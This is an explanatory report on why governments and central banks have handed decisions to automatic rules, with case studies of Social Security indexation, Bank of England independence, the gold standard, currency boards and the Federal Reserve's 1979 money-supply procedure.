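# Historical cases of leaders handing decisions to automatic rules and machines

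## Rules, machines and the pressures to give up discretion

Leaders decide many things case by case, such as what to pay pensioners this year, where to set the interest rate, whether to lend to a particular customer, and whether a radar signal means an attack. At times they have let a formula or a machine decide instead. Governments have done this with currencies, budgets and benefits, lenders with loans, and investors with trades. At least one nuclear power partly automated the order to retaliate.

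Social Security, the United States' federal pension and disability programme, is a mild example. Until 1975 benefits rose only when Congress passed a law to raise them, which it did sporadically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2023). Since then a formula has set the increases. Each autumn officials compare a consumer price index for the third quarter with the same quarter a year before, and benefits go up by any percentage rise. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026) gives the October 2026 result as 3.6 per cent, or about $75 a month on the average retirement benefit. Congress did not vote on that figure, or on the 14.3 per cent increase of 1980 or the zero increases of 2009, 2010 and 2015 listed in the agency's *Automatic Determinations*.

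Before 1975 Congress had discretion over Social Security increases, meaning that it could decide each case on its merits when it arose. It then adopted an automatic rule, a formula or condition fixed in advance that settles the decision without fresh judgement. Many automatic rules have a trigger, the measured event that sets them in motion. The Social Security formula originally produced an increase only if inflation was at least 3 per cent. An override is a human decision that replaces the rule's result in one case and leaves the rule in force. The published price figures gave an increase of 2.4 per cent for December 1999, and a later Act of Congress in effect made it 2.5 per cent. The formula ran as before the following year. An escape clause is part of the rule and allows its suspension under stated conditions. The European Union's deficit limits have one for "exceptional and temporary"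 circumstances, as Hefeker and Neugart note in *Policy Rules and Political Polarization* (2024).

### How far, and to whom

Leaders can hand over decisions to different degrees. In the weakest arrangement, the formula or machine only gives advice. In a stronger one, its answer is the default, but someone can change it. For example, a bank's computer may mark a loan application for refusal, and a loan officer may still approve it. An officer who must justify every change in writing, and who is personally responsible if the loan goes bad, will probably change few. In a still stronger arrangement, the system acts by itself and a person can only stop it. In the strongest, nobody can stop it, either because no one has the authority or because it finishes before anyone could intervene.

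That last distinction is harder to draw than it looks, because the usefulness of a formal veto depends on how long it takes to use and how many people have to agree. Congress can still block a Social Security increase, but it would have to pass an Act in the roughly eleven weeks between the October announcement and the January payments. A supervisor on a trading floor may only need to press a button, but may have less than a second to do so before it is too late.

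Handing a decision to a rule also differs from handing it to other people, although economists often explain the two in the same way. In 1997 Britain handed decisions on interest rates to other people. Until then the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, set rates and the Bank of England advised. In the months before the May election the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected the Bank's advice to raise rates, as Salib and Ghazaleh recount in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025). On 6 May, four days after taking office, his successor Gordon Brown announced that a Monetary Policy Committee of nine would set rates by majority vote. The government still chose the inflation target, which was at first 2.5 per cent.

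Under this arrangement the committee chose the interest rate itself, and only one trigger was automatic. If inflation strayed more than one percentage point either side of the target, the Governor had to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the committee was doing about it and when inflation would return to target. The trigger did not change interest rates. In a speech on the subject, which the Bank of England reprinted in its bulletin that August, Brown warned that holding inflation to target after an outside shock could cause undesirable swings in output, so the committee would have to use its judgement. Discretion therefore moved from a minister to nine officials, whereas with Social Security nobody made the yearly decision any more.

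A committee can respond to events its founders did not foresee, and the Bank's broadly worded objectives later left it room to develop quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of government bonds. But a committee can also be lobbied, and a government can appoint members who are likely to favour its views. A price index is harder to influence, although the people who compile it could still be pressured.

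### Whose discretion

Brown gave up a power he could have used himself the next month, which is the plainest sense of voluntarily surrendering discretion. Even here, "the leader" may be more than one person. In 1988 an earlier Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, proposed independence for the Bank in a memorandum to the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher. She refused because she thought people would see it as "an abdication by the Chancellor". She too would have lost out, because control of interest rates was useful at elections. The Treasury considered the idea four times between 1988 and 1993 without result.

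The 1998 Act that put Brown's plan into law also took the power away from every Chancellor after him, though they had not volunteered to give it up. Some leaders want this result, and Hefeker and Neugart list the wish to restrict successors with different aims among a government's possible reasons for adopting rules. One legislature generally cannot bind the next, so a leader with this purpose has to make the rule harder to repeal, for instance by putting it in a constitution or a treaty.

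When the directors of a bank choose to install a scoring system, its loan officers have to follow it and lose discretion, while the directors lose very little. The directors may well gain power, since they now control thousands of decisions that they could previously only supervise. Such cases are weak evidence that leaders willingly give up power to machines, because the discretion that was lost belonged to their subordinates.

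### Why leaders do it

Economists most often point to the commitment problem, in which people disbelieve a promise because they can see that its maker will later gain by breaking it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the argument in 1977. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and unions and firms believe it and agree wages for the year. A little more inflation than they expected would now make labour cheaper and create jobs, perhaps just before an election. But unions and firms can foresee this, so they settle on higher wages at the start, and the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. This can happen even to a competent and honest government. Gilardi explains in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) that even a change of policy made for the common good defeats itself once people expect it. A government that cannot change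 course can therefore do better than one that is free to choose what seems best each time.

The drawback is that a leader bound by a rule cannot respond to shocks. Hefeker and Neugart use a model to weigh this drawback against the rule's benefits. They find that the leader with the most ambitious aims, and so the most temptation, does best under a strict rule. A leader with modest aims prefers no rule, and leaders in between do best under a rule with an escape clause.

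Britain's experience in 1997 offers some support. Two weeks after announcing the change, Brown told Parliament that long-term interest rates had already fallen by over 0.3 percentage points. Lenders accept lower rates when they expect less inflation, so we would expect a fall if the commitment argument is right. But the fall was measured over only two weeks, just after a change of government that may also have affected rates, and Brown had an interest in showing that his policy was working.

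Avoiding blame is a less flattering motive. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in the 1980s that voters punish losses more than they reward gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit. They will then favour making someone or something else responsible for unpopular results. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, built a model of this in which politicians want re-election and bureaucrats want to look competent. Voters know who does what, and judge the politician only on the tasks that the politician has kept. If voters do not mind risk, the chance of re-election is one half whoever does the work, and the politician picks the division of tasks that brings the most benefit for the least effort. Blame affects the choice only if voters dislike risk, in which case politicians prefer to hand over tasks in which much can go wrong.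 The main example is monetary policy. Alesina and Tabellini expect politicians to keep redistribution, which helps to build winning coalitions, and policies such as trade that attract campaign money.

Social Security doesn't fit this well. Raising pensions is redistribution and usually popular, yet Congress gave the decision away. A formula such as a price index also can't be punished the way a scapegoat can. The political scientist Neil Mitchell, writing about his book *Why Delegate?*, recalls that in 1502 Cesare Borgia left the cruelties of his rule to a minister, whose execution then apparently pleased the public. With an automatic rule, anger might fade because it has no target, or it might return to whoever wrote the rule.

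Theodore Porter, a historian of science, attributed the pressure to give up discretion to distrust. His book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) examines why officials and professionals adopt quantitative methods. Its core argument, given in *Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996), is that tacit knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods suit audiences far outside them. An official under suspicion benefits from a rule because outsiders can check whether the official followed it, whether or not the answer is good. Some of Porter's best evidence comes from high-energy physics, where this pressure to be accountable is weak. High-energy physicists are among the most mathematical of professionals, but Porter found that they depend heavily on personal assessments of one another, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.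 If impersonal rules came from a liking for numbers, physicists should rely on them most.

Porter sees some reason for the distrust. In the Triple Canopy interview *The Greatest Number*, he points out that people with discretion may favour those close to them, which is especially hard on people seen as different. He would still let professional discretion temper the rules.

Competition leaves leaders less choice about whether to automate. A lender who pays staff to read every application may lose business to a rival who scores applications in seconds, and a trader who waits for a colleague's approval may miss a price. Both might prefer a market where everyone kept human judgement, but they automate because their competitors have.

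Leaders may also give up discretion because they fear acting too late. A commander with only minutes between warning and impact may doubt that people can decide and act in time, and so fix the response beforehand. Economists make a less urgent version of this argument about recessions, since aid that requires a new law may arrive after the recession has ended.

### Telling the pressures apart

Brown's decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates fits several of these explanations. His letter to the Governor promised greater credibility for monetary policy. He also complained that the old procedures were "ad hoc" and "personalised", and the new ones addressed distrust by requiring the committee to publish its minutes and votes within six weeks. There is a hint of blame avoidance too, since a party that expects rates to rise has an extra reason to let somebody else raise them. Ed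 Balls, Brown's adviser, later recalled that Labour had not campaigned on the plan because the Bank had been calling for higher rates, and opponents could have said that a vote for Labour was a vote for dearer borrowing.

Public statements are weak evidence of motive here, because a leader can respectably claim to be seeking credibility but not to be avoiding blame. Brown spoke in the Commons of ending "short-term political manipulation" (Hansard, 1997), as any Chancellor in his place would have. Lawson's private memorandum of 1988 is somewhat better evidence for the commitment motive, because he was not writing for voters. But he was still writing to persuade, and he included an argument about keeping the Bank out of a future European central bank because he knew it would appeal to Thatcher.

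In 2002 Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven European countries for formal independence and found that those in economic sectors tended to be more independent. This fits the commitment argument, because a government that has just opened its electricity market needs private investors, who know they cannot easily recover money spent on a power station. However, the scores measure legal provisions, and a minister can still informally influence a legally independent regulator.

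Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, compared regulators with central banks. If governments delegate to bind their successors, those most likely to lose office to opponents should delegate most. Regulators fit this pattern, but central banks are less independent where the risk of replacement is higher. Central banks are also more independent in countries with many veto players, the parties and institutions that must agree to a change of policy, perhaps because independence is not credible when a government can easily withdraw it. Regulators are more independent in countries with few veto players, perhaps because having many already keeps policy stable and delegation would add little. Gilardi treats the contrast as an unsolved puzzle. It is at least a reason not to assume that governments have the same motive for delegating to two similar institutions, let alone to a central bank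 and a missile system.

For other devices, the evidence has to come from timing and design. A leader with a commitment problem would probably advertise the rule, make it hard to repeal, and want it most where results depend on what other people expect. A leader who fears blame would probably adopt it shortly before bad news and point to it afterwards. Where distrust drives the change, rules should come after a scandal, a lawsuit or an inquiry, and should apply first to the officials with the least prestige. Where competition drives it, each firm should automate soon after its rivals, and some may even welcome a ban that binds them all. The fear of acting too late should weaken as warning times lengthen.

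The Bank of England Act 1998, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets the Treasury take back decisions on monetary policy by directing the Bank if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. A Treasury order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. Salib and Ghazaleh call this an executive override, but this report treats it as an escape clause because the Act itself states the conditions. A minister told Parliament that sterling's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would probably not have qualified, while an event like the Gulf War might. No government has used the power. When people speculated that ministers had considered it during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Chancellor denied it and the Governor said that suspending the price stability objective would be "a catastrophic mistake".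 An escape clause may go unused because the arrangement works, or because using it would be too damaging.

Three questions therefore apply to every device, from a currency peg to a launch system: which decision leaders handed over, under what pressure they did so, and whether and how anyone took the decision back. Taking it back can mean overriding a single result, exempting a group of people, suspending the rule for a time or repealing it. Another option is to leave the rule running and add a second automatic rule to restrain it, such as one that halts trading when prices fall too far.

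## Fixing a currency to gold or to another currency

A government that fixes its currency promises to exchange it for gold, or for another country's money, at a set price. To keep that promise, it has to give up most of its control over how much money circulates and what interest rates borrowers pay. Economists usually cite the commitment problem to explain why governments accept this loss of control.

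### The commitment problem in numbers

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates the problem with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know the government will want to protect the houses once they are up, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It makes the best choice it can each time and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building there would have spared it the expense.

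Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the same argument about inflation into a form that can be worked by hand. Slightly simplified, the policymaker wants to keep this quantity as low as possible:

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

L is the policymaker's loss for the year, π is the inflation rate in per cent, and πᵉ is the rate people expected when they agreed their wages and loans. The first term is the harm from inflation, which rises faster than inflation, so 4 per cent does four times the harm of 2 per cent. The second term is the benefit of inflation above the expected rate, and b is the benefit per percentage point. Surprise inflation creates jobs and shrinks what the government owes. Barro and Gordon estimated that with a US public debt of about $1 trillion in 1981, one unexpected point of inflation was worth around $10 billion to the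 government.

Let b be 4. Once people have settled their expectations, the policymaker can change only inflation, π. A little more inflation does harm at a rate of π and brings benefits at a rate of 4, so the policymaker does best by setting π at 4, whatever people expect. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent from the start. The surprise is then zero, nobody gains a job, and the loss is ½ × 4², or 8.

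| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People believe the promise, and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Policymaker delivers zero, but nobody expected it | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The policymaker gets the best result by breaking a promise that people believe. In the last row, an honest policymaker with a bad reputation does worse by holding inflation at zero than by allowing it, because wages have already gone up by 4 per cent and employers can't afford them.

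Fear of losing a good reputation can partly replace a formal rule, more so for patient governments than for impatient ones. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the policymaker again. In this example, breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 this year and a loss of 8 next year. The policymaker will always break that promise, because next year's losses count for less than this year's. If they count for 90 per cent as much, the lowest inflation rate the policymaker can credibly promise is about 0.2 per cent. If they count for only half as much, as they might for a minister who expects to be out of office by then, it is about 1.3 per cent.

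The example makes rules look better than they are, because it leaves out wars, bank runs and other shocks. Barro and Gordon also concede that economists have not explained very convincingly why inflation is so harmful, and without that harm there would be little to gain from a rule.

### How the gold standard worked

The United States fixed the price of gold at $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, apart from a suspension that began in the Civil War. Britain fixed a price in pounds, and the two prices implied an exchange rate of about $4.87 to the pound.

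When British people bought more from America than they sold there, they had to sell pounds to get dollars, and the pound weakened. It could not fall much further than the cost of sending gold from London to New York, which Officer's *Gold Standard* puts at about 0.6 per cent just before the First World War. Beyond that point, a trader could get more dollars by exchanging pounds for gold at the Bank of England, shipping the gold and selling it in New York.

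The Bank now had less gold, and the notes it had taken in were out of circulation. To make sure it could redeem the remaining notes, it raised its interest rate and lent less. Higher rates attracted money from abroad. Over time they also reduced spending, prices and wages, until British goods were cheap enough to sell. Where wages did not fall, workers lost their jobs. The Bank therefore could not keep interest rates low in a slump while gold was leaving, and it could not let the pound fall to help exporters.

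Officer doubts part of this textbook account. Gold flows were small, and in the leading countries prices and interest rates mostly rose and fell together, although in theory they should have moved in opposite directions. Central banks also often ignored the "rules of the game", under which they were supposed to tighten credit when they lost gold and loosen it when they gained gold. The Bank of England followed the rules on lending more closely than any other central bank, but still broke them more often than not. It changed its interest rate almost 200 times between 1880 and 1913, and sometimes redeemed its notes in worn, underweight coins to discourage gold exports.

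Bazot, Monnet and Morys (2022), in *Taming the Global Financial Cycle*, measured how much freedom the gold standard left central banks. They collected the monthly balance sheets of all 21 central banks that existed between 1891 and 1913 to see what happened after the Bank of England raised its rate. On average, the other central banks passed on only about a fifth of the rise, whereas a tightly binding gold standard would have forced them to match it. They lent more at home to make up for the gold and foreign currency they were losing, and those in poorer countries quietly made gold harder to obtain. The United States had no central bank before 1913, and market interest rates there reacted two to four times as strongly as in countries that had one.

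Even so, the economist Stanley Fischer judged that the gold standard came closer to a regime of rules than the system that replaced it. Both views can be right, because they concern different decisions. In the leading countries, the price of gold was automatic for decades at a time, but officials always used their judgement in setting interest rates, partly to keep the gold price where it was.

### A rule with a wartime escape clause

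Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that this fixed price was a solution to the commitment problem, and that it came with an unwritten escape clause. In a major war, a government could stop redeeming its notes for gold and print money, on the understanding that it would return to gold at the old price after the emergency. Britain suspended convertibility in 1797, when its gold reserves were running low and France was threatening to invade, and resumed it in 1821. The United States suspended it from 1862 to 1878.

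The clause was valuable because the government would return to gold at the old price. A government that would later repay in sound money could borrow at lower interest during a war. After the Civil War, investors accepted lower interest on bonds payable in paper dollars than on bonds payable in gold, which makes sense only if they expected the paper to rise in value. Italy was off gold more than half the time, and between 1866 and 1883 its government paid over 2 percentage points a year more than France to borrow. The gap fell to almost nothing while Italy was on gold from 1884 to 1894. It's hard to know how much of this was due to gold, since Italy returned to gold when its budget was under control, and lenders care about budgets too. Later, when Italy was off gold again but often ran a budget surplus, the gap shrank to half a point.

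The escape clause was unwritten, so nobody could tell at the time whether a government was using it or breaking the rule. Britain's war ended in 1815, but the Bank of England kept asking for more time before resuming gold payments, and Bordo and Kydland count those delays as discretion. In America, the law that set a date for resumption passed a lame-duck Congress by a single vote. Lenders who had counted on repayment at the old gold price were right in both cases, but they could easily have been wrong.

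### From 1914 to 1933

The First World War triggered the clause again. Britain restricted gold exports and propped up the pound until 1919, then let it fall. It had dropped to $3.18 by February 1920. An official committee under Walter Cunliffe, the governor of the Bank of England, had recommended a return to gold. Sawyer (2025) recounts in *Mr Churchill, Mr Keynes and the UK's Re-Entry...* that the City of London, the Labour Party and the trade unions all supported this. Union leaders believed that inflation made prices rise faster than wages.

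The law restricting gold exports was due to expire at the end of 1925, so doing nothing would have returned Britain to the gold standard. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was uneasy and told officials that the policy favoured finance at the expense of production. On 17 March 1925 he invited supporters and opponents, among them the economist John Maynard Keynes, to debate it over dinner. Reginald McKenna, a former Chancellor invited as an opponent, gave in: "There's no escape, you have to go back; but it will be hell." Churchill announced the return in April at the old rate of $4.86 to the pound. His doctor later recorded him calling it the biggest blunder of his life. Churchill had the formal power to refuse, but his prime minister, his officials and the Bank of England had in effect already decided.

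At that rate British prices were about 10 per cent too high, by Officer's account, and exporters struggled for the next six years. In the summer of 1931 bank failures in Austria and Germany led investors to doubt London as well. According to the Treasury's press notice of 20 September, reproduced in The National Archives' *Going off gold*, withdrawals since mid-July had exceeded £200 million and the Bank had about £130 million in gold left. Parliament had just passed a severe budget to reassure lenders, but the withdrawals continued.

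The next day Philip Snowden, now Chancellor, asked the Commons to suspend one subsection of the Gold Standard Act. He read out the wording that made the Bank "bound to sell to any person who makes a demand" (*Philip Snowden's Speech to the House of Commons, 1931*). In August he had warned that leaving gold would halve workers' standard of living. In its notice, the Treasury presented the suspension as a government decision made after consulting the Bank, but according to James Ashley Morrison, the Bank acted abruptly and alone on 18 September. The suspension was officially only "for the time being", but Britain never went back. By February 1932 a Treasury official was calling for an interest rate of 3 per cent and plenty of cheap money for industry, which the duty to defend the gold price had ruled out.

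The United States also left the gold standard without a war to justify it. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set out to raise prices by devaluing the dollar, and the government later fixed the price of gold at $35 an ounce and banned residents from owning it. Bordo and Kydland call this a clear case of discretion.

Countries that took the decision back and devalued their currencies tended to recover more by 1935. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries, leaving out the United States because the Depression had largely started there. For each country they compared industrial production in 1935 with the gold value of its currency, both as a percentage of the 1929 level. Each extra point of devaluation went with about 0.69 points more production, and differences in devaluation accounted for 56 per cent of the differences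 in production. The fitted line puts production at about 113 per cent of its 1929 level for a country whose currency had fallen to 59 per cent of its old gold value, as Britain's had, and at 85 per cent for a country that had not devalued, such as France.

Ten countries is a small sample, but Eichengreen and Sachs give persuasive reasons to think that devaluation led to recovery rather than the reverse. They report that devaluation came first in every case. The growing economies were also gaining gold, so growth can hardly have forced them off it. They add that a country's attachment to gold depended largely on its experience in the 1920s. The French had lived through a frightening inflation and would not consider devaluing before 1936. This suggests that the countries with the strongest reason to commit to gold after one crisis were the slowest to abandon it in the next.

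Some of the gain came at other countries' expense, since countries that devalued drew gold away from those that did not. Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that all countries would have recovered faster if they had devalued together and expanded their money supplies.

### Argentina ties its hands

A currency board is a stricter version of the same promise. It issues local money only in exchange for a reserve currency such as the dollar, at a fixed rate, and keeps enough reserves to buy all of that money back. Bazot and colleagues found that central banks under the gold standard cushioned the loss of reserves by lending more at home. A currency board in its pure form cannot do this, because it cannot lend to the government or to banks in trouble. Morys finds that outside conditions fully determined a country's interest rates in only a few cases, including some Latin American pegs to the dollar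 in the 1990s.

Argentina adopted the best known of these in 1991. Prices had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in 1989 and more than 2,000 per cent in 1990, and several plans to stop inflation had failed. President Carlos Menem and his economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, faced the situation in the last row of the table. Nobody believed a promise of low inflation, so keeping one would have meant a deep recession. The Convertibility Law, which Congress passed in March 1991, fixed the currency to the dollar, soon at one peso to one dollar, and required the central bank to back its money with foreign reserves. Only another Act of Congress could change the rate. The law also gave ministers a reason to refuse anyone who wanted them to print money, although fear of another hyperinflation is probably enough to explain why they wanted the law.

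By 1994 inflation was under 5 per cent. The peg survived a run on the banks in 1995, after Mexico's devaluation, but keeping it brought a recession and unemployment above 18 per cent. Many people took its survival as proof that the peg would last. Firms and families borrowed in dollars because interest rates were lower and the law guaranteed that a peso could be exchanged for a dollar.

The trouble began in 1998. The dollar was strong, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's main trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentina could become competitive again only if wages and prices fell, which was slow and made debts harder to repay. As the recession dragged on, lenders demanded higher interest from a government that already had large debts and could not print money to pay them. In 2001 Cavallo, back in office, made limited changes to the rule, arranging a more favourable exchange rate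 for trade and a plan to bring the euro into the peg. Bordo and Kydland had warned a decade earlier that if people suspect such technical adjustments are really discretion, they start to expect more of it.

At the start of December 2001, with depositors emptying their accounts, Argentina's government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. More than thirty people died in the riots that followed, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. The government stopped paying on more than $80 billion of bonds, then the largest government default in history. Congress ended convertibility on 6 January 2002, and by the middle of the year a dollar cost nearly four pesos. Output fell by about 11 per cent in 2002, to about 18 per cent below its 1998 level. Unemployment passed 21 per cent, and more than half of the urban population fell below the official poverty line.

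The currency board contributed to the crisis by preventing devaluation, the usual remedy for a strong currency, and by leaving the central bank with little to lend during the bank run. The government had also borrowed too much for a country that could not devalue, and a floating peso would not have eliminated its dollar debts.

### Hong Kong and Bulgaria

Hong Kong set up its currency board in October 1983, after talks between Britain and China over the territory's future caused a run on its currency. The rate was fixed at HK$7.80 to the US dollar. Speculators attacked the peg during the Asian financial crisis, and in October 1997 the overnight interest rate between banks briefly reached about 280 per cent. In August 1998 the government spent roughly US$15 billion on local shares to defeat traders who were betting against the currency and the stock market together. The rule did not require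 this, so officials were using discretion in the stock market to protect an automatic rule for the currency. The peg held, and consumer prices then fell for most of the next five years. Homes lost around two-thirds of their value between 1997 and 2003.

Bulgaria adopted a currency board in July 1997, after a banking collapse and after prices had more than tripled in a single month. The board fixed the lev to the German mark and later to the euro. Inflation had fallen to low single digits by the end of 1998. The board lasted through the global financial crisis, though unemployment more than doubled between 2008 and 2013.

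Hong Kong and Bulgaria had advantages that Argentina lacked. Hong Kong had huge reserves, almost no public debt and wages that could fall. Bulgaria kept its public debt low. It also did most of its trade with the rest of Europe, so a euro peg suited its exporters better than a dollar peg suited Argentina's.

### Does a costly exit make a better promise?

Supporters of currency boards argue that a rule is more believable if leaving it would do great economic harm. But such a rule may also do more damage if it fails. The evidence only partly supports the claim about credibility. Bulgaria's inflation fell quickly after it adopted a currency board. In Argentina, however, borrowers paid higher interest on peso loans than on dollar loans throughout the 1990s, so lenders never fully believed that the peso would keep its fixed value against the dollar.

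Debt explains why a currency rule can fail violently. When Britain left gold in 1931, most British borrowers owed pounds, and a cheaper pound did not increase their debts. Many American contracts in 1933 promised payment in gold, and Congress had to cancel those clauses so that devaluation would not ruin the debtors. By 2001 most bank loans in Argentina were in dollars. When the peg broke, a firm that earned pesos would have owed nearly four times as much, so the government converted bank loans to pesos at the old rate and made banks, savers and taxpayers share the loss. People had borrowed in dollars because they trusted the peg, and their debts increased the harm from ending it. A rule can therefore become more damaging to abandon the longer it seems to work, even if nobody designed it that way.

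Three currency boards, one of which collapsed, are too few to tell how often boards collapse. Hong Kong's has never broken, so we don't know what would happen if it did. Bulgaria's exit shows that a country can leave a currency board without a collapse. On 1 January 2026 it adopted the euro at the rate it had kept since 1999, so the switch did not increase anyone's debts. Bulgaria did not regain the power to set interest rates, which passed to the European Central Bank's governing council. The head of Bulgaria's central bank now has a seat on that council.

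## Formulas for money growth and interest rates

A country without a currency peg still has to decide how much money to create and what interest rate to set. In most rich countries a central bank committee does this by judgement. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), the American economist Milton Friedman proposed using a formula instead. The money supply would grow by the same percentage every year, somewhere between 3 and 5 per cent, whatever was happening in the economy.

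### Friedman's rule

The arithmetic behind the rule starts from an identity:

MV = PY

M is the stock of money, and V, its velocity, is the number of times a year people spend each dollar. Their product is total spending, which by definition equals the price level, P, times the quantity of goods and services sold, Y. Inflation is therefore roughly money growth plus velocity growth minus output growth. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity is steady, money growth of 3 per cent keeps prices stable, and money growth of 5 per cent brings inflation of about 2 per cent. A money growth rule works only if velocity is steady or changes predictably.

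Friedman distrusted central bankers mainly because he thought they knew too little. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), he and Anna Schwartz showed that the American money stock fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, although the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have stopped it. They blamed this partly on the 1928 death of Benjamin Strong, the able head of the New York Fed. Friedman concluded that a system that depends so heavily on one person is a bad one. He also thought that changes in monetary policy take effect after long and variable delays, so a central bank that reacts to a slump may end up feeding the boom that follows.

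Friedman's concern differs from the commitment problem, in which a competent policymaker does harm by giving in to temptation. The policymaker he had in mind could be honest and patient and still make things worse. Friedman adapted Clemenceau's remark about war and the generals to say that money was too serious a matter to leave to central bankers. In later interviews, he said he would happily replace the Fed with a computer.

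### October 1979

When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, consumer prices were rising by about 12 per cent a year. The Fed already announced targets for money growth, but it often missed them. In practice its policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, chose a narrow range for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The New York Fed then supplied whatever reserves banks needed to keep the rate in that range. In September the Fed's board raised its own lending rate by half a point. The vote was four to three, and traders took the split as a sign that the board would not raise rates much further.

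At an unannounced meeting on Saturday 6 October, the committee agreed to control the quantity of reserves and let the interest rate move. It first chose a growth rate for M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking accounts. Staff then estimated the reserves that banks would have to hold if M1 grew at that rate. They subtracted the amount they expected banks to borrow directly from the Fed, and the New York Fed supplied the rest.

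Suppose banks would need $40 billion of reserves, and staff expected them to borrow $1.5 billion of that. The New York Fed would supply the other $38.5 billion. If M1 then grew too fast and banks needed $40.5 billion, the New York Fed would still supply $38.5 billion. Banks would have to borrow the extra from the Fed, which discouraged frequent borrowing, or bid for each other's reserves. The federal funds rate would rise without anyone voting to raise it. The committee kept a range for the rate, but widened it to between 11.5 and 15.5 per cent.

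Interest rates then moved further than almost anyone had expected. The federal funds rate averaged nearly 18 per cent in April 1980. President Carter had imposed credit controls in March, and people cut their borrowing so sharply that the money supply shrank. By July the rate was about 9 per cent. Money growth recovered, and the rate passed 19 per cent in January 1981 and again that summer. Home builders posted blocks of timber to the Fed in protest. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest since the 1930s. By then inflation had fallen to about 4 per cent, from a peak of nearly 15 per cent in 1980.

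In the summer of 1982 an Oklahoma bank, Penn Square, failed, and Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments to its foreign lenders, many of them large American banks. M1 was growing faster than its target, which under the 1979 procedure should have pushed interest rates up. The committee had already let rates fall, and on 5 October it decided to put much less weight on M1. The official explanation was that M1 would be hard to interpret, because a large batch of tax-exempt savings certificates was about to mature and banks would soon be offering new kinds of account. Volcker presented the change as temporary, but the Fed never reversed it, and in 1987 it stopped setting a target for M1.

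This exit was much easier than Argentina's. The committee had adopted the procedure by its own vote and could drop it the same way, and nobody had signed contracts that depended on the M1 target.

### Belief or cover

Charles Schultze, Carter's chief economic adviser, had opposed the change. He later told the journalist William Greider, for *Secrets of the Temple* (1987), that the Fed could not politically have kept raising interest rates openly. In his account, the new procedure let the Fed avoid blame by saying that it was only controlling the money supply and that the market was raising rates.

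Volcker's account in *Changing Fortunes* (1992), a memoir written with the Japanese official Toyoo Gyohten, describes something closer to a commitment problem. He thought ordinary people understood that inflation had something to do with too much money. He also thought that once the Fed had publicly tied itself to the money supply, it would find it hard to back off when interest rates became painful. Memoirs tend to flatter their authors, but here Volcker admits that he didn't fully trust the committee, himself included, to keep policy tight without a rule.

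The transcripts are better evidence, because members did not expect the public to read them. The Fed acknowledged only in 1993 that it had kept them. *The Reform of October 1979* (2005), by David Lindsey, Athanasios Orphanides and Robert Rasche, draws on the 1979 transcripts. It concludes that the committee had lost faith in small, finely judged changes in interest rates and wanted a politically acceptable plan that would break visibly with the past and allow large increases in rates. So members cared about appearances, but they also expected the plan to work.

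In the spring of 1980, the committee let interest rates halve in three months while inflation was near its peak. It would hardly have done so if it had just wanted an excuse for high rates, which suggests the formula was more than a pretext. But the formula had less effect on rates than the public supposed. In 1989 Timothy Cook, an economist at the Richmond Fed, examined each of the period's policy actions and attributed about two-thirds of the policy-related movement in the federal funds rate to judgement and the rest to the automatic mechanism. For example, officials changed the reserve path between meetings and added a surcharge for banks that borrowed often.

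Probably most officials believed they had to slow money growth, but few believed in Friedman's fixed rule. It is also hard to tell whether they used a rule for political cover or to commit themselves to slowing money growth, since a rule that lets officials deny responsibility for high interest rates also makes it easier for them to keep rates high. Friedman complained in 1984 that the Fed had adopted monetarist language without the policy, and that money growth had become more erratic. He was right about money growth, so the episode was not a fair test of his rule, though the next few years did test its underlying assumption.

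### When money stopped predicting spending

From the 1950s until 1981 the velocity of M1 rose by about 3 per cent a year, steadily enough to plan around. In 1982 M1 grew by about 8.5 per cent and total spending by less than 4 per cent, so velocity fell by between 4 and 5 per cent. If the Fed had held M1 growth to 5.5 per cent, the top of its target range that year, and velocity had fallen just as much, spending would have grown by only about 1 per cent, in what was already the worst recession since the Second World War.

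Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had described this kind of failure in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an observation that became known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about Britain, where a stable relationship between money and interest rates had broken down in the early 1970s. British banks soon provided another example. From 1973 the Bank of England at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks arranged for customers to lend to each other through tradable bills, which the money figures left out, so lending continued while measured money growth looked modest. After the authorities removed the penalties in June 1980, the broad money measure jumped by about 5 per cent in a month.

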